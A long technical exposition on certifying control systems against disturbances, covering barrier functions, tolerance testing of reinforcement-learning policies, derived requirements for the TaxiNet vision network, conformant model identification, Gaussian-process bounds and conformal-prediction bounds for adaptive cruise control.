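These formulas give a limit above which no certificate can exist, so an assessor who receives one for a deviation above the limit knows that the certificate contains a mistake. They don't guarantee that a certificate exists below the limit. When Trodden and colleagues compared the formulas with exact thresholds from an exhaustive search, some were tight and others gave limits that were too high. The formulas are still a quick first test because they need only a few evaluations. They also help with choosing actuators. For example, the balancing robot can withstand W = 1 only if its correction reaches at least 1.2.

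### When the analysis fails before the system does

A failed attempt at a certificate is only weak evidence that the system cannot withstand the assumed disturbance. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that barrier functions usually certify only part of the largest possible safe set for a given disturbance bound. If that part is empty, the method may have missed a safe set that exists.

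Methods can differ greatly in how much they can certify. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, trained a neural controller together with its certificate, using counterexamples to the certificate's condition to guide the training. They certified a region up to 78 times larger than a standard method based on matrix inequalities did. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, compared their method with one that replaces all nonlinear terms with a worst-case Lipschitz bound. Their method handled nonlinear terms up to 188 times larger and certified safe sets up to 4.1 times larger. These are best cases in simulation, but they show that a method can fail to find a safe set even when one exists. The choice of form can have the same effect,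 as Wabersich and Zeilinger's example showed.

A certificate and an impossibility result therefore give lower and upper bounds on the critical disturbance. If an engineer has certified the balancing robot at W = 0.5 and the formula rules out everything above 0.83, the critical disturbance lies between those two values. When the gap is wide, improving the analysis may cost less than upgrading the hardware.

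### Giving the network its share

The disturbance that a system can withstand is a total, and every entry in the inventory of deviations uses some of it. For a learned controller, one entry can be the network's own error, and the engineer has some control over its size. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) deals with networks that imitate a model predictive controller, which plans a short trajectory at every step and is often too slow to run on board. The natural order would be to train the network, measure how far its commands differ from the original's and then hope that the system can take it. The paper reverses this:

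1. Choose the largest error that the network may make, and treat it as a disturbance on the control input.
2. Use a limit on how fast the dynamics can change to convert this into a disturbance on the state.
3. Design the original controller to withstand that disturbance.
4. Select data and train until the network provably stays within the permitted error.

The original controller's guarantees also hold for any network that passes the last step. Suppose the drone can withstand a total disturbance of 2 m/s², and wind and mass error account for 1.6 m/s² of it. The network's commands may then differ from the original's by at most 0.4 m/s². This gives the training team a target that follows from the safety requirement. The last step is the difficult one because a low average error on test data does not prove that the error stays within 0.4 m/s² everywhere.

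### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a trained policy

Many learned controllers are not trained by imitation. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, usually called a policy, may have no formula for what it can withstand, and it will often withstand less than the best possible controller would. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which every possible run still meets the requirement. The deviations are changes in the parameters of the simulated system, such as mass, friction or the strength of the steering.

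Computing the exact set of deviations the system can withstand is intractable for a neural network in a complicated simulator. An alternative is to search for the smallest deviation that makes the policy violate its safety requirement, since small deviations are the most likely to occur. The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, and the lower layer looks for the run with the smallest safety margin under that deviation. A negative margin means that the run violated the requirement. The upper layer then uses these margins to choose new deviations, looking for violations close to the training conditions. In the reported experiments, the upper layer could try 100 deviations and the lower layer could run 100 simulations for each, for a total of 10,000 simulations per search.

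The margins alone can be a poor guide to where to search. One benchmark, CarRun, is a simulated race car that has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Two multipliers determine how strongly it responds to commands. At two settings, the distance from the training conditions was almost the same (0.190 and 0.184), and so was the worst margin (0.130 and 0.125). But when Zhang and colleagues compared the car's worst run at each setting with its worst run under training conditions, the similarity was 0.900 for the first and 0.995 for the second. The search concentrated on the first setting because it had changed the car's behaviour more. They reason that policies overfit to the simulator they were trained in, and that unfamiliar behaviour is an early sign that a policy may fail.

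The table gives the smallest deviation at which each search found a violation. The single-layer search is an existing tool that combines distance and safety margin in one objective.

| Benchmark | Single-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
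| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not possible with the tool | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

On the lunar lander, the single-layer search found no violations, which could have made the lander look like the most tolerant of the six benchmarks. The two-layer search with similarity found 84 violations in three runs, and the nearest was closer to the training conditions than the nearest in any other benchmark. A violation proves that the system's tolerance ends at that deviation or a smaller one, but a search that finds none proves very little, so its result should not go into a certificate as a bound.

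Sampling can at least attach a confidence level to the result. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ran 10,000 episodes for every policy and noise level, and counted an episode as a failure if the policy missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. It accepts a noise level only if the failure probability is at most 5 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence across all the noise levels jointly. One policy on a simulated navigation task, trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, failed in 2.9 per cent of episodes without noise. With random errors in its commands, scaled to a tenth of their range, it failed in 3.0 per cent, so that noise level was accepted. When the sensor readings also had errors on the same scale, it failed in 68 per cent.

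Sensor noise probably caused most of that. On a car task, the same command noise raised another policy's failure rate from 19.5 to 20.4 per cent, but half as much noise on the sensors alone raised it to 74.5 per cent. A drone policy that has withstood gusts in every test may therefore fail with a poor altimeter. Tolerance has to be worked out for each entry in the inventory, and for entries in combination. Some policies in these tests failed too often even without noise, so GS and colleagues would not accept them at any noise level. A pass allows up to one failure in twenty under random noise, which is much weaker than a guarantee against every disturbance within a bound.

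Testing only the extremes is also unsafe. Checking the corners of a parameter range is enough for a linear safety condition, but a trained policy may pass at the corners and fail somewhere between them. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) trains policies against difficult variants of the simulator. One of them did better with inertia scaled to 0.5 than to 0.6, although 0.6 is closer to normal. Such training does widen the range of conditions a policy can withstand. On a simulated running robot, an ordinary policy got sharply worse outside the range of physical parameters used in training, while the robustly trained one declined only mildly. However, these experiments measured reward, and a policy can keep a high reward while breaking a safety rule.

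If a safety filter supervises the policy, the certificate depends on how much deviation the filter can withstand. The policy's tolerance then mainly determines how often the filter has to intervene.

### Deriving what a vision network must get right

A camera makes the problem harder, because nobody can state a useful limit on how wrong a network will be about an image it has never seen. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues leave the network out of the analysis and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. Their example is TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same system. TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aeroplane's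 distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The aeroplane must stay within 8 m of the line and head within 35° of the line's direction.

The derivation goes as follows:

1. Separate the controller and the model of the aeroplane, which standard tools can check exhaustively, from the camera and the network, which they cannot.
2. Divide positions and headings into bands. In the coarsest version the aeroplane is left of centre, central (within 2.7 m) or right of centre, and it is heading left, straight (within about 11.7°) or right. The network then has nine possible outputs.
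3. Check the system with perfect vision. A violation at this stage would be the controller's fault, and no requirement on the network could cure it. There was none.
4. Now let the network output anything at all, however wrong, and find every sequence of positions and outputs that ends in a violation.
5. Work backwards from each violation to the output that made it unavoidable, and forbid that output in that situation.

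What remains is the weakest assumption about the network. Every network that satisfies it keeps the modelled aeroplane safe, and any network that does not can cause a safety violation.

The result is less strict than requiring correct outputs. The controller maps the nine outputs to only three commands (left, straight and right), with three outputs for each, so a wrong output is acceptable if it leads to a safe command.

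| True situation | Safe commands | Acceptable outputs out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Central, heading straight | Any | 9 |
| Central, heading left | Straight or right | 6 |
| Right of centre, heading straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right of centre, heading right | Left only | 3 |

The situations on the other side mirror these. In the last row, the aeroplane is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right and is turning further away, so it has to turn left at once. The network can output the true situation, "right of centre, heading straight" or "central, heading right", because all three make the controller turn left. The other six outputs lead off the taxiway or past 35°. In the first row, the network can output anything for one step without harm.

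This changes what counts as a good network. Păsăreanu's slides on the same system, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give mean errors of about 1.2 m in position and 7.9° in heading, well below the limits of 8 m and 35°. But in the model that the team built from 11,108 test images, the network was most accurate when the aeroplane was central, where accuracy mattered least. It chose the right band 96 per cent of the time in that position, but called the aeroplane central in 68 per cent of cases when it was left of centre. These figures do not show that the aeroplane would leave the taxiway, because a wrong "central" does no harm if the network gets the heading right, but they do show which images the developers should collect next. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, the industrial partner uses the derived requirements in this way,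 to work out what to demand of the network.

The true position is unknown in operation, so the team also derived an assumption about the sequence of outputs alone, which a monitor can check. This assumption is stricter because it must hold whatever the true position is, and for some systems it may be so strict that no sequence satisfies it. For TaxiNet it had only 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aeroplane model. With much finer bands and 303 possible outputs, deriving it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

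Nobody has proved that TaxiNet satisfies either assumption, and the team considers a proof infeasible for a network and camera this complex. In their probabilistic model, the chance that the outputs violate the stricter assumption approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Like the drone's D ≤ 2 m/s², the derived assumption depends on the model behind it, in which an aeroplane moves exactly one band at a time, as a real one may not.

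### Choosing a bound between two limits

The calculation gives an upper limit on the bound, and measurements give a lower one, by methods that are a subject of their own. The rule for choosing a bound follows directly:

(what the data demand) ≤ D ≤ (what the system can withstand).

Suppose the drone has to work at 2 m/s down to a height of 1 m, so it can withstand disturbances of up to 2 m/s², and D should be at least 1.5 m/s² based on the flight logs. Any value between the two gives a certificate that is both provable and relevant. With D = 1.5 m/s², the drone can wait until 0.8 m to brake, and with D = 2 m/s² it has to start at 1 m. If the task never takes it below 1 m at that speed, the larger value doesn't restrict the task, and it covers some of the disturbances missing from the logs.

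Suppose the drone moves to a site with downdraughts of 2.5 m/s². The interval is now empty. In a downdraught that strong, the drone brakes from a height of 1 m at only 1.5 m/s² and hits the ground at 1 m/s. The proof still goes through if the engineer leaves D at 2 m/s², but it doesn't cover the downdraughts at the new site. D is the wrong number to adjust to make the proof work, because it is the only one in the calculation that the engineer can change without changing anything physical.

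Before redesigning anything, the engineer should check that the interval is really empty. A state-dependent set may fit where a constant one does not, and a less conservative method may certify more. A bound that adapts in flight is another possibility, with risks of its own. If the interval is still empty, there are three things to change:

- **The hardware.** Rotors that can brake at 4.5 m/s² would let the drone stop within 1 m. For the balancing robot, running the controller twice as often would also help. The tilt would then grow by about 9.5 per cent per step, and the critical disturbance would rise from 83 to 91 per cent of the input's strength, provided that both have half as long to act in each step.
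- **The task.** The drone can descend at 1.7 m/s instead of 2 m/s, or start to brake at 1.33 m. For an unstable system, wider limits on the state may not help at all.
- **The operating domain.** The operator can keep the drone away from the buildings that cause the downdraughts, or ground it in strong wind.

Restricting the operating domain is the only legitimate way to lower the bound. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* treats the disturbance set as part of the conditions in which the system may operate. On that view, reducing D from 2.5 to 2 m/s² means committing not to fly where the air accelerates the vehicle by more than 2 m/s², and someone must be able to keep that commitment.

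## Fitting a worst-case bound to measured data

An engineer can find the lower limit on D by running the model alongside recorded flights and taking the largest difference between the two. This leaves open which model to use and how likely the next flight is to differ from it by more than that amount.

### A model and a box that explain every sample

Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, fit the model and the bound together. They call a model conformant if its disturbance set is large enough to explain every measurement, and they look for the conformant model with the smallest set:

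1. Record the state x, the input u and the next state x⁺ at many moments. The samples can come from several short experiments, which helps if the system is unstable.
2. Choose a form for the model, here x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c + w, where the matrices A and B and the offset c are unknown.
3. Let the disturbance w lie in a box with an unknown half-width g in each direction.
4. Find the A, B, c and g that make the sum of the half-widths as small as possible, while every sample satisfies |x⁺ − Ax − Bu − c| ≤ g in every direction.

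The last step is a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints, so standard software solves it quickly. The directions share no unknowns, so minimizing the sum also minimizes the box's volume.

The linear program can give a very different model from ordinary least squares. Suppose an engineer has ten samples of the drone's unexplained acceleration in a hover and ten at full thrust. In the hover, nine are 0 m/s² and one is 1 m/s². At full thrust, nine are 1 m/s² and one is 0. Least squares predicts the averages, 0.1 and 0.9 m/s², so its largest error is 0.9 m/s². The linear program predicts 0.5 m/s² in both cases, so its error is 0.5 m/s² on every sample. That is worse than least squares on most samples, but a worst-case certificate depends only on the largest error.

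Gruber and Althoff compared the two approaches on a simulated mass on a spring. When they fitted the model by least squares and then found the smallest set containing its errors, the set's size fluctuated as they added data and sometimes exceeded the true size. When they fitted the model and the set together, the set grew steadily towards the true size from below.

If the real system has the assumed form, the size of the fitted box can only approach that of the true box from below. The true model with the true box is consistent with every sample, so the linear program can always find a box at least as small. With limited data, the fitted box is almost always too small.

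A few extreme samples also determine the whole fit. With three state variables and two inputs, each direction has seven unknowns, so about seven samples fix the answer and deleting the others would not change it. A single sensor glitch can therefore determine D. Because a real gust can look just like a glitch, an engineer should delete a sample only with evidence that the sensor failed.

An older approach fixes the disturbance bound first and then looks for model parameters that agree with the data. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) reports that on real robot arms, often no parameters agreed with the data, so the experimenters had to raise the bound by hand. They also excluded outliers.

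### How often new data break the bound

Gruber and Althoff tested their safety filter on a simulated unstable system with three state variables. The disturbances were uniformly distributed in a box of ±0.04 in each direction, but the filter was not given these bounds. From 100 training samples, the linear program found a box with faces between 0.0361 and 0.0395 from zero and about 90 per cent of the true box's volume. Over the next 100,000 steps, the disturbance fell outside the current box 38 times, mostly early on. Each time, the filter moved the violated face out to the new value.

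We can predict this number without knowing anything about the system. If the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the first n + 1 is equally likely to have the largest value in the first direction. The newest sample therefore sets a record, and violates the box's upper limit in that direction, with probability 1/(n + 1). Adding up these probabilities from the 101st sample to the 100,100th gives about ln(100,100/100), or 6.9 records. The box has six faces, so we should expect about 41 violations, give or take six.

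The expected number of records does not depend on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution would give as many as a uniform one, though the later records would exceed the old limit by more. The expected number keeps growing, by about 14 for every tenfold increase in the length of the run.

For the drone, only the downward limit matters. If the engineer has n independent samples and the drone then collects m more, the probability that at least one new sample exceeds all the logged ones is m/(n + m). With 1,000 logged samples and a one-minute flight at ten samples a second, that is 600/1,600, or 37.5 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the engineer would need 59,400 logged samples, or 99 minutes of flight. Even that would not be enough, because successive wind samples resemble each other, so an hour of logs contains far fewer than 36,000 independent samples. For the same reason,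 tests of a bound should split the data by run and not by sample.

A violation invalidates the proof until the filter has repaired it, but it need not lead to a crash. Gruber and Althoff's repair keeps A and B fixed, enlarges the box, checks that a safe set still exists, and computes a new safe set and backup controller. The computation it needs therefore does not grow with the amount of data. In the three-dimensional example, a repair took 57 ms on average, less than the 100 ms time step. Over a run of nearly three hours, all 38 repairs took about two seconds in total.

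There is no formal guarantee during a repair, as Gruber and Althoff state. The filter meanwhile uses the old backup controller, whose proof relies on the bound that has just failed. Repairs take up only two seconds in three hours, but those seconds are atypical because each repair begins just after the system has received the strongest push so far in some direction. The enlarged box may also leave no safe set, in which case faster computation would not help.

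Repairs take longer in larger systems, even with a simplified calculation. They averaged 145 ms for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and 1.01 s for one with twelve. The example drone takes 0.8 s to make an emergency stop from 2 m/s, so a 1.01 s repair would finish after the drone had stopped.

These tests were also unusually favourable because the disturbances were independent, had a firm maximum and came from the same distribution in training and operation. An engineer cannot assume any of these conditions for wind.

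### The safety factor and its size

The fitted box is usually too small, so a common remedy is to multiply it by a safety factor. Gruber and Althoff object that nobody knows how to choose a factor that ensures safety indefinitely without being too conservative. In their three-dimensional example, a factor of 1.11 would have covered the true box, but we know this only because they chose the true box themselves.

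The right factor depends on how rare very large disturbances are, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Suppose an engineer has 100 samples and wants to cover the largest of 100,000. For a uniform distribution centred on zero, the largest of 100,000 is typically 1.02 times the largest of 100. For a normal distribution, the ratio is about 1.75. If the chance of exceeding a size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, as it can be for disturbances with rare extremes, the ratio is about 32. A factor of 1.5 would be larger than necessary in the first case, slightly too small in the second and far too small in the third.

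With 1.5 m/s² from the logs and a task limit of 2 m/s², the drone can be certified only if the factor is at most 1.33. An engineer might choose 1.3 for that reason, but the factor would then be based on what the drone can withstand, not on evidence about the wind. To check for this, an assessor should ask what factor the engineer would have chosen if the rotors were stronger.

Scaling the whole bound by a single factor can also enlarge parts that don't need it. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to a car brake on a test bench, then doubled one of the gains of the brake's pressure controller. The old model no longer covered the brake's behaviour between 0.2 and 0.4 s into a stop. Refitting with one new run increased the uncertainty in how fast pressure builds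 up by 32 per cent and the uncertainty in the torque reading by 170 per cent, but left the uncertainty in the pressure reading unchanged. A single factor would have had to be 2.7 to cover these increases, and would have enlarged all three uncertainties by 170 per cent.

When the design changes but there are no new measurements, the same paper does recommend enlarging the old set by a margin based on engineering judgement. It treats this as a temporary safeguard, without a statistical guarantee, until there are enough new runs to refit the set. This is a reasonable use of a safety factor, but a physical argument would be better where one exists, such as a limit on the torque a gust can exert on the vehicle at the highest permitted wind speed.

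### Three strengths of conformance

The definition of conformance used so far requires a model to account for each step separately, starting from a measured state. But engineers can often measure only some outputs, such as the drone's height, and need a model that holds over a whole run. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three relations between a model and the real system.

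| Relation | What the model has to match | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each measured output, one moment at a time | Limits on the outputs: a value that the model cannot reach, the system cannot reach |
| Trace conformance | The whole sequence of outputs, in a single run of the model | Also the order and timing of outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Every measured step, including the state | Also properties of the internal state |

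To see how the first two differ, suppose a model assumes that the drone's altimeter reads either 0.1 m too high or 0.1 m too low for a whole flight. The real altimeter switches from one to the other halfway through. The model allows each reading at the moment it occurs, so the readings are consistent with reachset conformance. But no single run of the model produces the switch, so trace conformance fails. A proof that the height stays above zero would carry over to the real drone, but a proof that the altimeter reading never jumps would not.

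*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) notes that reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, which specify outputs that must never occur, from a model to the real system. It also permits simpler models and smaller uncertainty sets. All three relations concern every run the real system could produce, but an engineer can check them only on recorded runs, so a fit to the data does not prove that any of them holds in general.

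### A guarantee for unseen runs

ConfID, a method by Lützow and colleagues, covers all three relations and bounds the probability that a new run will not fit. It starts from a given model, which may be nonlinear. The engineer chooses where uncertainty can enter, for instance in the motor commands, the motion and the sensor readings, and a linear program finds the smallest amounts of uncertainty that explain all the recorded runs. Only the program's constraints depend on the relation. For a nonlinear model, the program uses a linear approximation, and the method then enlarges the uncertainty to compensate for the approximation error.

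The guarantee uses the same argument as the count of records, with whole runs in place of samples. If the program has d unknown amounts of uncertainty, at most d of the recorded runs determine the answer. A new run that does not fit would have changed the answer if it had been in the data. Among n + 1 runs from the same distribution, the new one is as likely as any other to be one of these, so on average the model covers a new run with probability at least

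1 − d/(n + 1).

The brake model had six unknown amounts of uncertainty and was fitted to six runs, so the formula guarantees an average coverage of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. The model covered the two runs held out for checking, but Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need many more runs. The formula requires 119 runs to guarantee an average coverage of 95 per cent.

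This is an average, so an unlucky set of runs could give a worse model. A second formula gives the confidence of reaching a particular level of coverage. In an example with a pendulum and five unknowns, 500 runs are enough to guarantee 95 per cent coverage with more than 99.9999 per cent confidence. Guaranteeing 98 per cent coverage with the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two alternatives, giving each method 200 runs and repeating the comparison 50 times. The first alternative fits the same linear program to most of the runs, then scales the result by what is in effect a safety factor, calculated from the remaining runs by conformal prediction. The second, called the residual box, takes the largest prediction errors and scales them in the same way.

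On a simulated quadrotor 5 per cent heavier than its model, like the drone in the earlier example, ConfID's models covered at least 90 per cent of new runs in all 50 repetitions. Coverage fell below 90 per cent in up to 12 repetitions with the first alternative and up to 16 with the residual box, partly because the scaling factor depended on only 12 runs. The residual box also gave output sets about 30 per cent larger.

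The industrial-robot tests used measured data from a six-joint KUKA arm. ConfID's trace-conformant models reproduced 98 per cent of new runs on average, compared with 96 per cent for each alternative, and the residual box's sets were about 10 per cent larger than ConfID's. This advantage was smaller than on the quadrotor. Each run was a half-second window taken at random from recordings of 34 movements. The guarantee is for filtered signals and covers other windows from the same recordings, but not new movements. In some cases, a steep friction term made the nonlinear model's error bound diverge.

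Models fitted for reachset conformance covered almost all new pendulum runs at each moment, but reproduced none of them as a whole. The same happened with the quadrotor. Requiring trace conformance enlarged the quadrotor's output sets by about 1 per cent, and requiring simulation conformance enlarged them by 67 per cent. Trace conformance therefore seems a sensible default if the certificate uses only outputs, but a filter that restarts its prediction from the measured state at every step needs simulation conformance.

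None of these guarantees holds when operating conditions change. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, fitted a model to ten runs in which a robot arm hit a board at 0.1 or 0.2 m/s. The model also covered every measurement at three speeds in between. It failed at 0.25 m/s because the stronger impact tilted the robot's mounting, which had not happened noticeably at the lower speeds. Adding one run at 0.25 m/s to the data made the model cover both that speed and 0.225 m/s. For the drone, this suggests collecting flight data in the strongest permitted wind and with the heaviest permitted load instead of adding more calm flights.

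### Assuming smoothness instead of a maximum

A state-dependent set can be tighter than a box, but it replaces an assumption about the size of the disturbance with one about its smoothness.

The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, the limit on the rate of change introduced earlier. Suppose there is a steady downdraught beside a building, and the drone measures 0.5 m/s² at one point and 0.9 m/s² at another, 1 m away. Between the two points, the downdraught can be as strong as

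(0.5 + 0.9 + L × 1)/2.

The steepest measured slope is 0.4 m/s² per metre. Doubling it, as Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest, gives a slope bound of L = 0.8 and a disturbance bound of 1.1 m/s². But if the edge of the downdraught is sharp and the true L is 4, the downdraught could reach 2.7 m/s² between the measurements, more than the drone can withstand in its task.

More measurements reduce the dependence on L. With L = 4 and measurements every 10 cm, the downdraught between two neighbouring points can exceed the average of their measured values by at most 0.2 m/s². In three dimensions, though, this spacing requires at least a thousand measurements per cubic metre. Noise can also make the estimate of L far too high, as well as too low. If two measurements 1 cm apart each have an error of up to 0.05 m/s², the slope calculated from them can be 10 even where the air is uniform.

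A Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) that grows with distance from the data. Fisac and colleagues used one to learn the disturbances on their quadrotor and monitored it in flight. To turn the uncertainty into a bound, one multiplies it by a factor β:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x), with β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) derives this version from earlier results. R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the fit, K contains the model's assumed correlations between the measured points, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. An engineer who knows the noise can calculate everything except B, an upper limit on the function's norm. The norm is larger for functions that take larger values or change more sharply than the model expects.

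Suppose the drone measures a downdraught of 1 m/s² at one point, and the model has a prior standard deviation of 1 m/s² and assumes a correlation of 0.8 with a second point. At the second point, the prediction is 0.8 m/s² and the uncertainty is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 m/s². Without noise, β equals B. If B = 1.5, the downdraught there is at most 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.7 m/s², which the drone can handle, but if B = 3, it could be as high as 2.6 m/s², which is too much for the drone. The measurement shows only that B is at least 1, the norm of the fitted curve, so it cannot determine which value is right.

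The best evidence on what happens when people guess B, the limit on the norm, comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a controller by trying settings on the real machine while avoiding unsafe ones. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, tries a setting only if a Gaussian-process bound indicates that it is safe. According to Fiedler and colleagues, all the implementations they know of replace the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong B led to significant safety violations in simulations, and concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be made safe in practice while they depend on B.

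A very large B does not solve the problem, because it can stop the algorithm from trying anything new. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same trade-off as for the drone's D, in which a high B makes the algorithm too cautious and a low B may lead it to try unsafe settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) argues that B is so hard to set that an algorithm with any fixed value has no formal safety guarantee in practice.

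B can be estimated from data, but only under other assumptions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that the norm of the fitted function tends to be too low. It therefore deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, under assumptions that it describes as less restrictive and easier to interpret.

Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on a Lipschitz constant alone and use the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try next. In their simulations, the method was safe and performed better than the existing algorithm on several classes of functions. The Lipschitz constant must still be correct, but it has a physical meaning, so it is easier to discuss with someone who knows the physical system.

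For a safety certificate, it helps to calculate the largest constant for which the proof still works. The drone can withstand 2 m/s², so L can be at most 2.6 in the example with two measurements. The engineer can then ask a specialist in urban wind whether a downdraught beside this building could change by more than 2.6 m/s² over a metre. In the Gaussian-process example the limit is B = 2, and it is hard to think of anyone who could say whether the downdraught satisfies it.

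## Setting a bound that may be exceeded with a chosen probability

If a disturbance such as wind or sensor noise has no firm maximum, an engineer can choose a bound that it exceeds only with a small, chosen probability. The resulting certificate guarantees safety only for a stated time and with a stated probability.

### Why the guarantee needs a time limit

If the downward disturbance on the drone follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and takes a new value ten times a second, it will exceed the rotors' braking limit of 4 m/s² about once in five million years. If it follows a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, it will exceed the limit about once every four and a half hours, because the Laplace distribution has heavier tails. In both cases the drone will eventually meet such a disturbance.

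Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that a system with unbounded noise leaves its safe set in finite time with probability one. At each step, the probability of a disturbance large enough to drive the system out is at least some p > 0. The probability of avoiding such a disturbance for n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. They therefore guarantee safety only over a horizon of H steps, with probability at least 1 − ε.

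A probabilistic barrier function provides this guarantee one step at a time. In every safe state there must be a command that keeps the next value of h above a chosen fraction of its present value with probability at least 1 − δ. If the controller always uses such a command, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. To achieve a given ε, the engineer sets

δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H),

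which is close to ε/H when ε is small. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each step has a chance of at least 1 − δ whatever happened before it. Independent disturbances satisfy this condition.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. Mestres and colleagues simulated a robot walking along a corridor with δ = 0.1, which guarantees safety over 20 steps with a probability of only 0.12. The robot stayed safe far more often than that, partly because a disturbance that breaks the barrier condition does not always push the robot out of the safe set. They also sent a real four-legged robot along a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates, using a filter based on disturbances from 5,000 earlier steps. The robot stayed in the safe set in four of five runs, but consistently left it when it had no filter or a filter that assumed no disturbance. With only five runs, the true success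 rate could be as low as 34 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### The conformal quantile rule

To find a bound that a new disturbance will exceed with probability at most δ, conformal prediction needs only a sorted list of past ones. With N calibration samples, the bound is the sample in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 samples and δ = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. As in the count of records, the new disturbance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, provided that it is independent of the samples and comes from the same distribution. With δ = 0.005, the rule asks for the 100th of 99 samples, which does not exist, so the data cannot support any finite bound at that level.

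Like ConfID's first guarantee, the 95 per cent is an average over calibration sets, but the drone flies with a bound computed from only one set. With 99 samples, about 44 per cent of calibration sets give a bound that covers less than 95 per cent of new disturbances, and one in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 91 per cent.

For a guarantee about the set in use, the engineer can raise the level from 1 − δ to

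1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

The resulting bound then has coverage of at least 1 − δ with confidence 1 − β. This correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality and requires many samples. For δ = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 600 to give a finite bound.

Both kinds of coverage also average over the conditions in the data. A bound can hold 95 per cent of the time overall while most of its failures occur on windy days, so it may be worth calibrating the bound separately for each condition.

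### A cruise-control study

Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, applied these rules to a simulated car following another. The unknown disturbance is the lead car's acceleration, and the safety function is

h = 2 × (gap − 20 m) + (lead car's speed − own speed).

A filter limits the following car's acceleration to keep h at or above zero unless the lead car brakes harder than the bound. The filter had to keep h at or above zero for 10 steps of 0.01 s with probability 0.8 (ε = 0.2) and 85 per cent confidence in the calibration set.

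The simulation drew the lead car's acceleration from a Laplace distribution with no values below −8 m/s². The controller had access only to 10,000 samples, not to the distribution or the limit. The formula for δ gives 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 0.022, so the bound for average coverage is set at the 97.8 per cent level. Hoeffding's correction raises the level to 99.2 per cent.

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 ten-second trials, each with a new calibration set. A trial met the criterion if h stayed non-negative throughout at least 80 per cent of the 0.1-second windows that started safe.

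| Basis of the bound | Braking covered, on average (m/s²) | Trials that met the criterion (85% required) |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 1.56 | 52.23% |
| Coverage for the set in use | 2.10 | 99.97% |
| Worst case | 8 | Not reported |

At the same speeds and gap, the filter with the 2.10 m/s² bound allowed 5.90 m/s² more acceleration than a worst-case filter. It also met the requirement, unlike the filter with average coverage.

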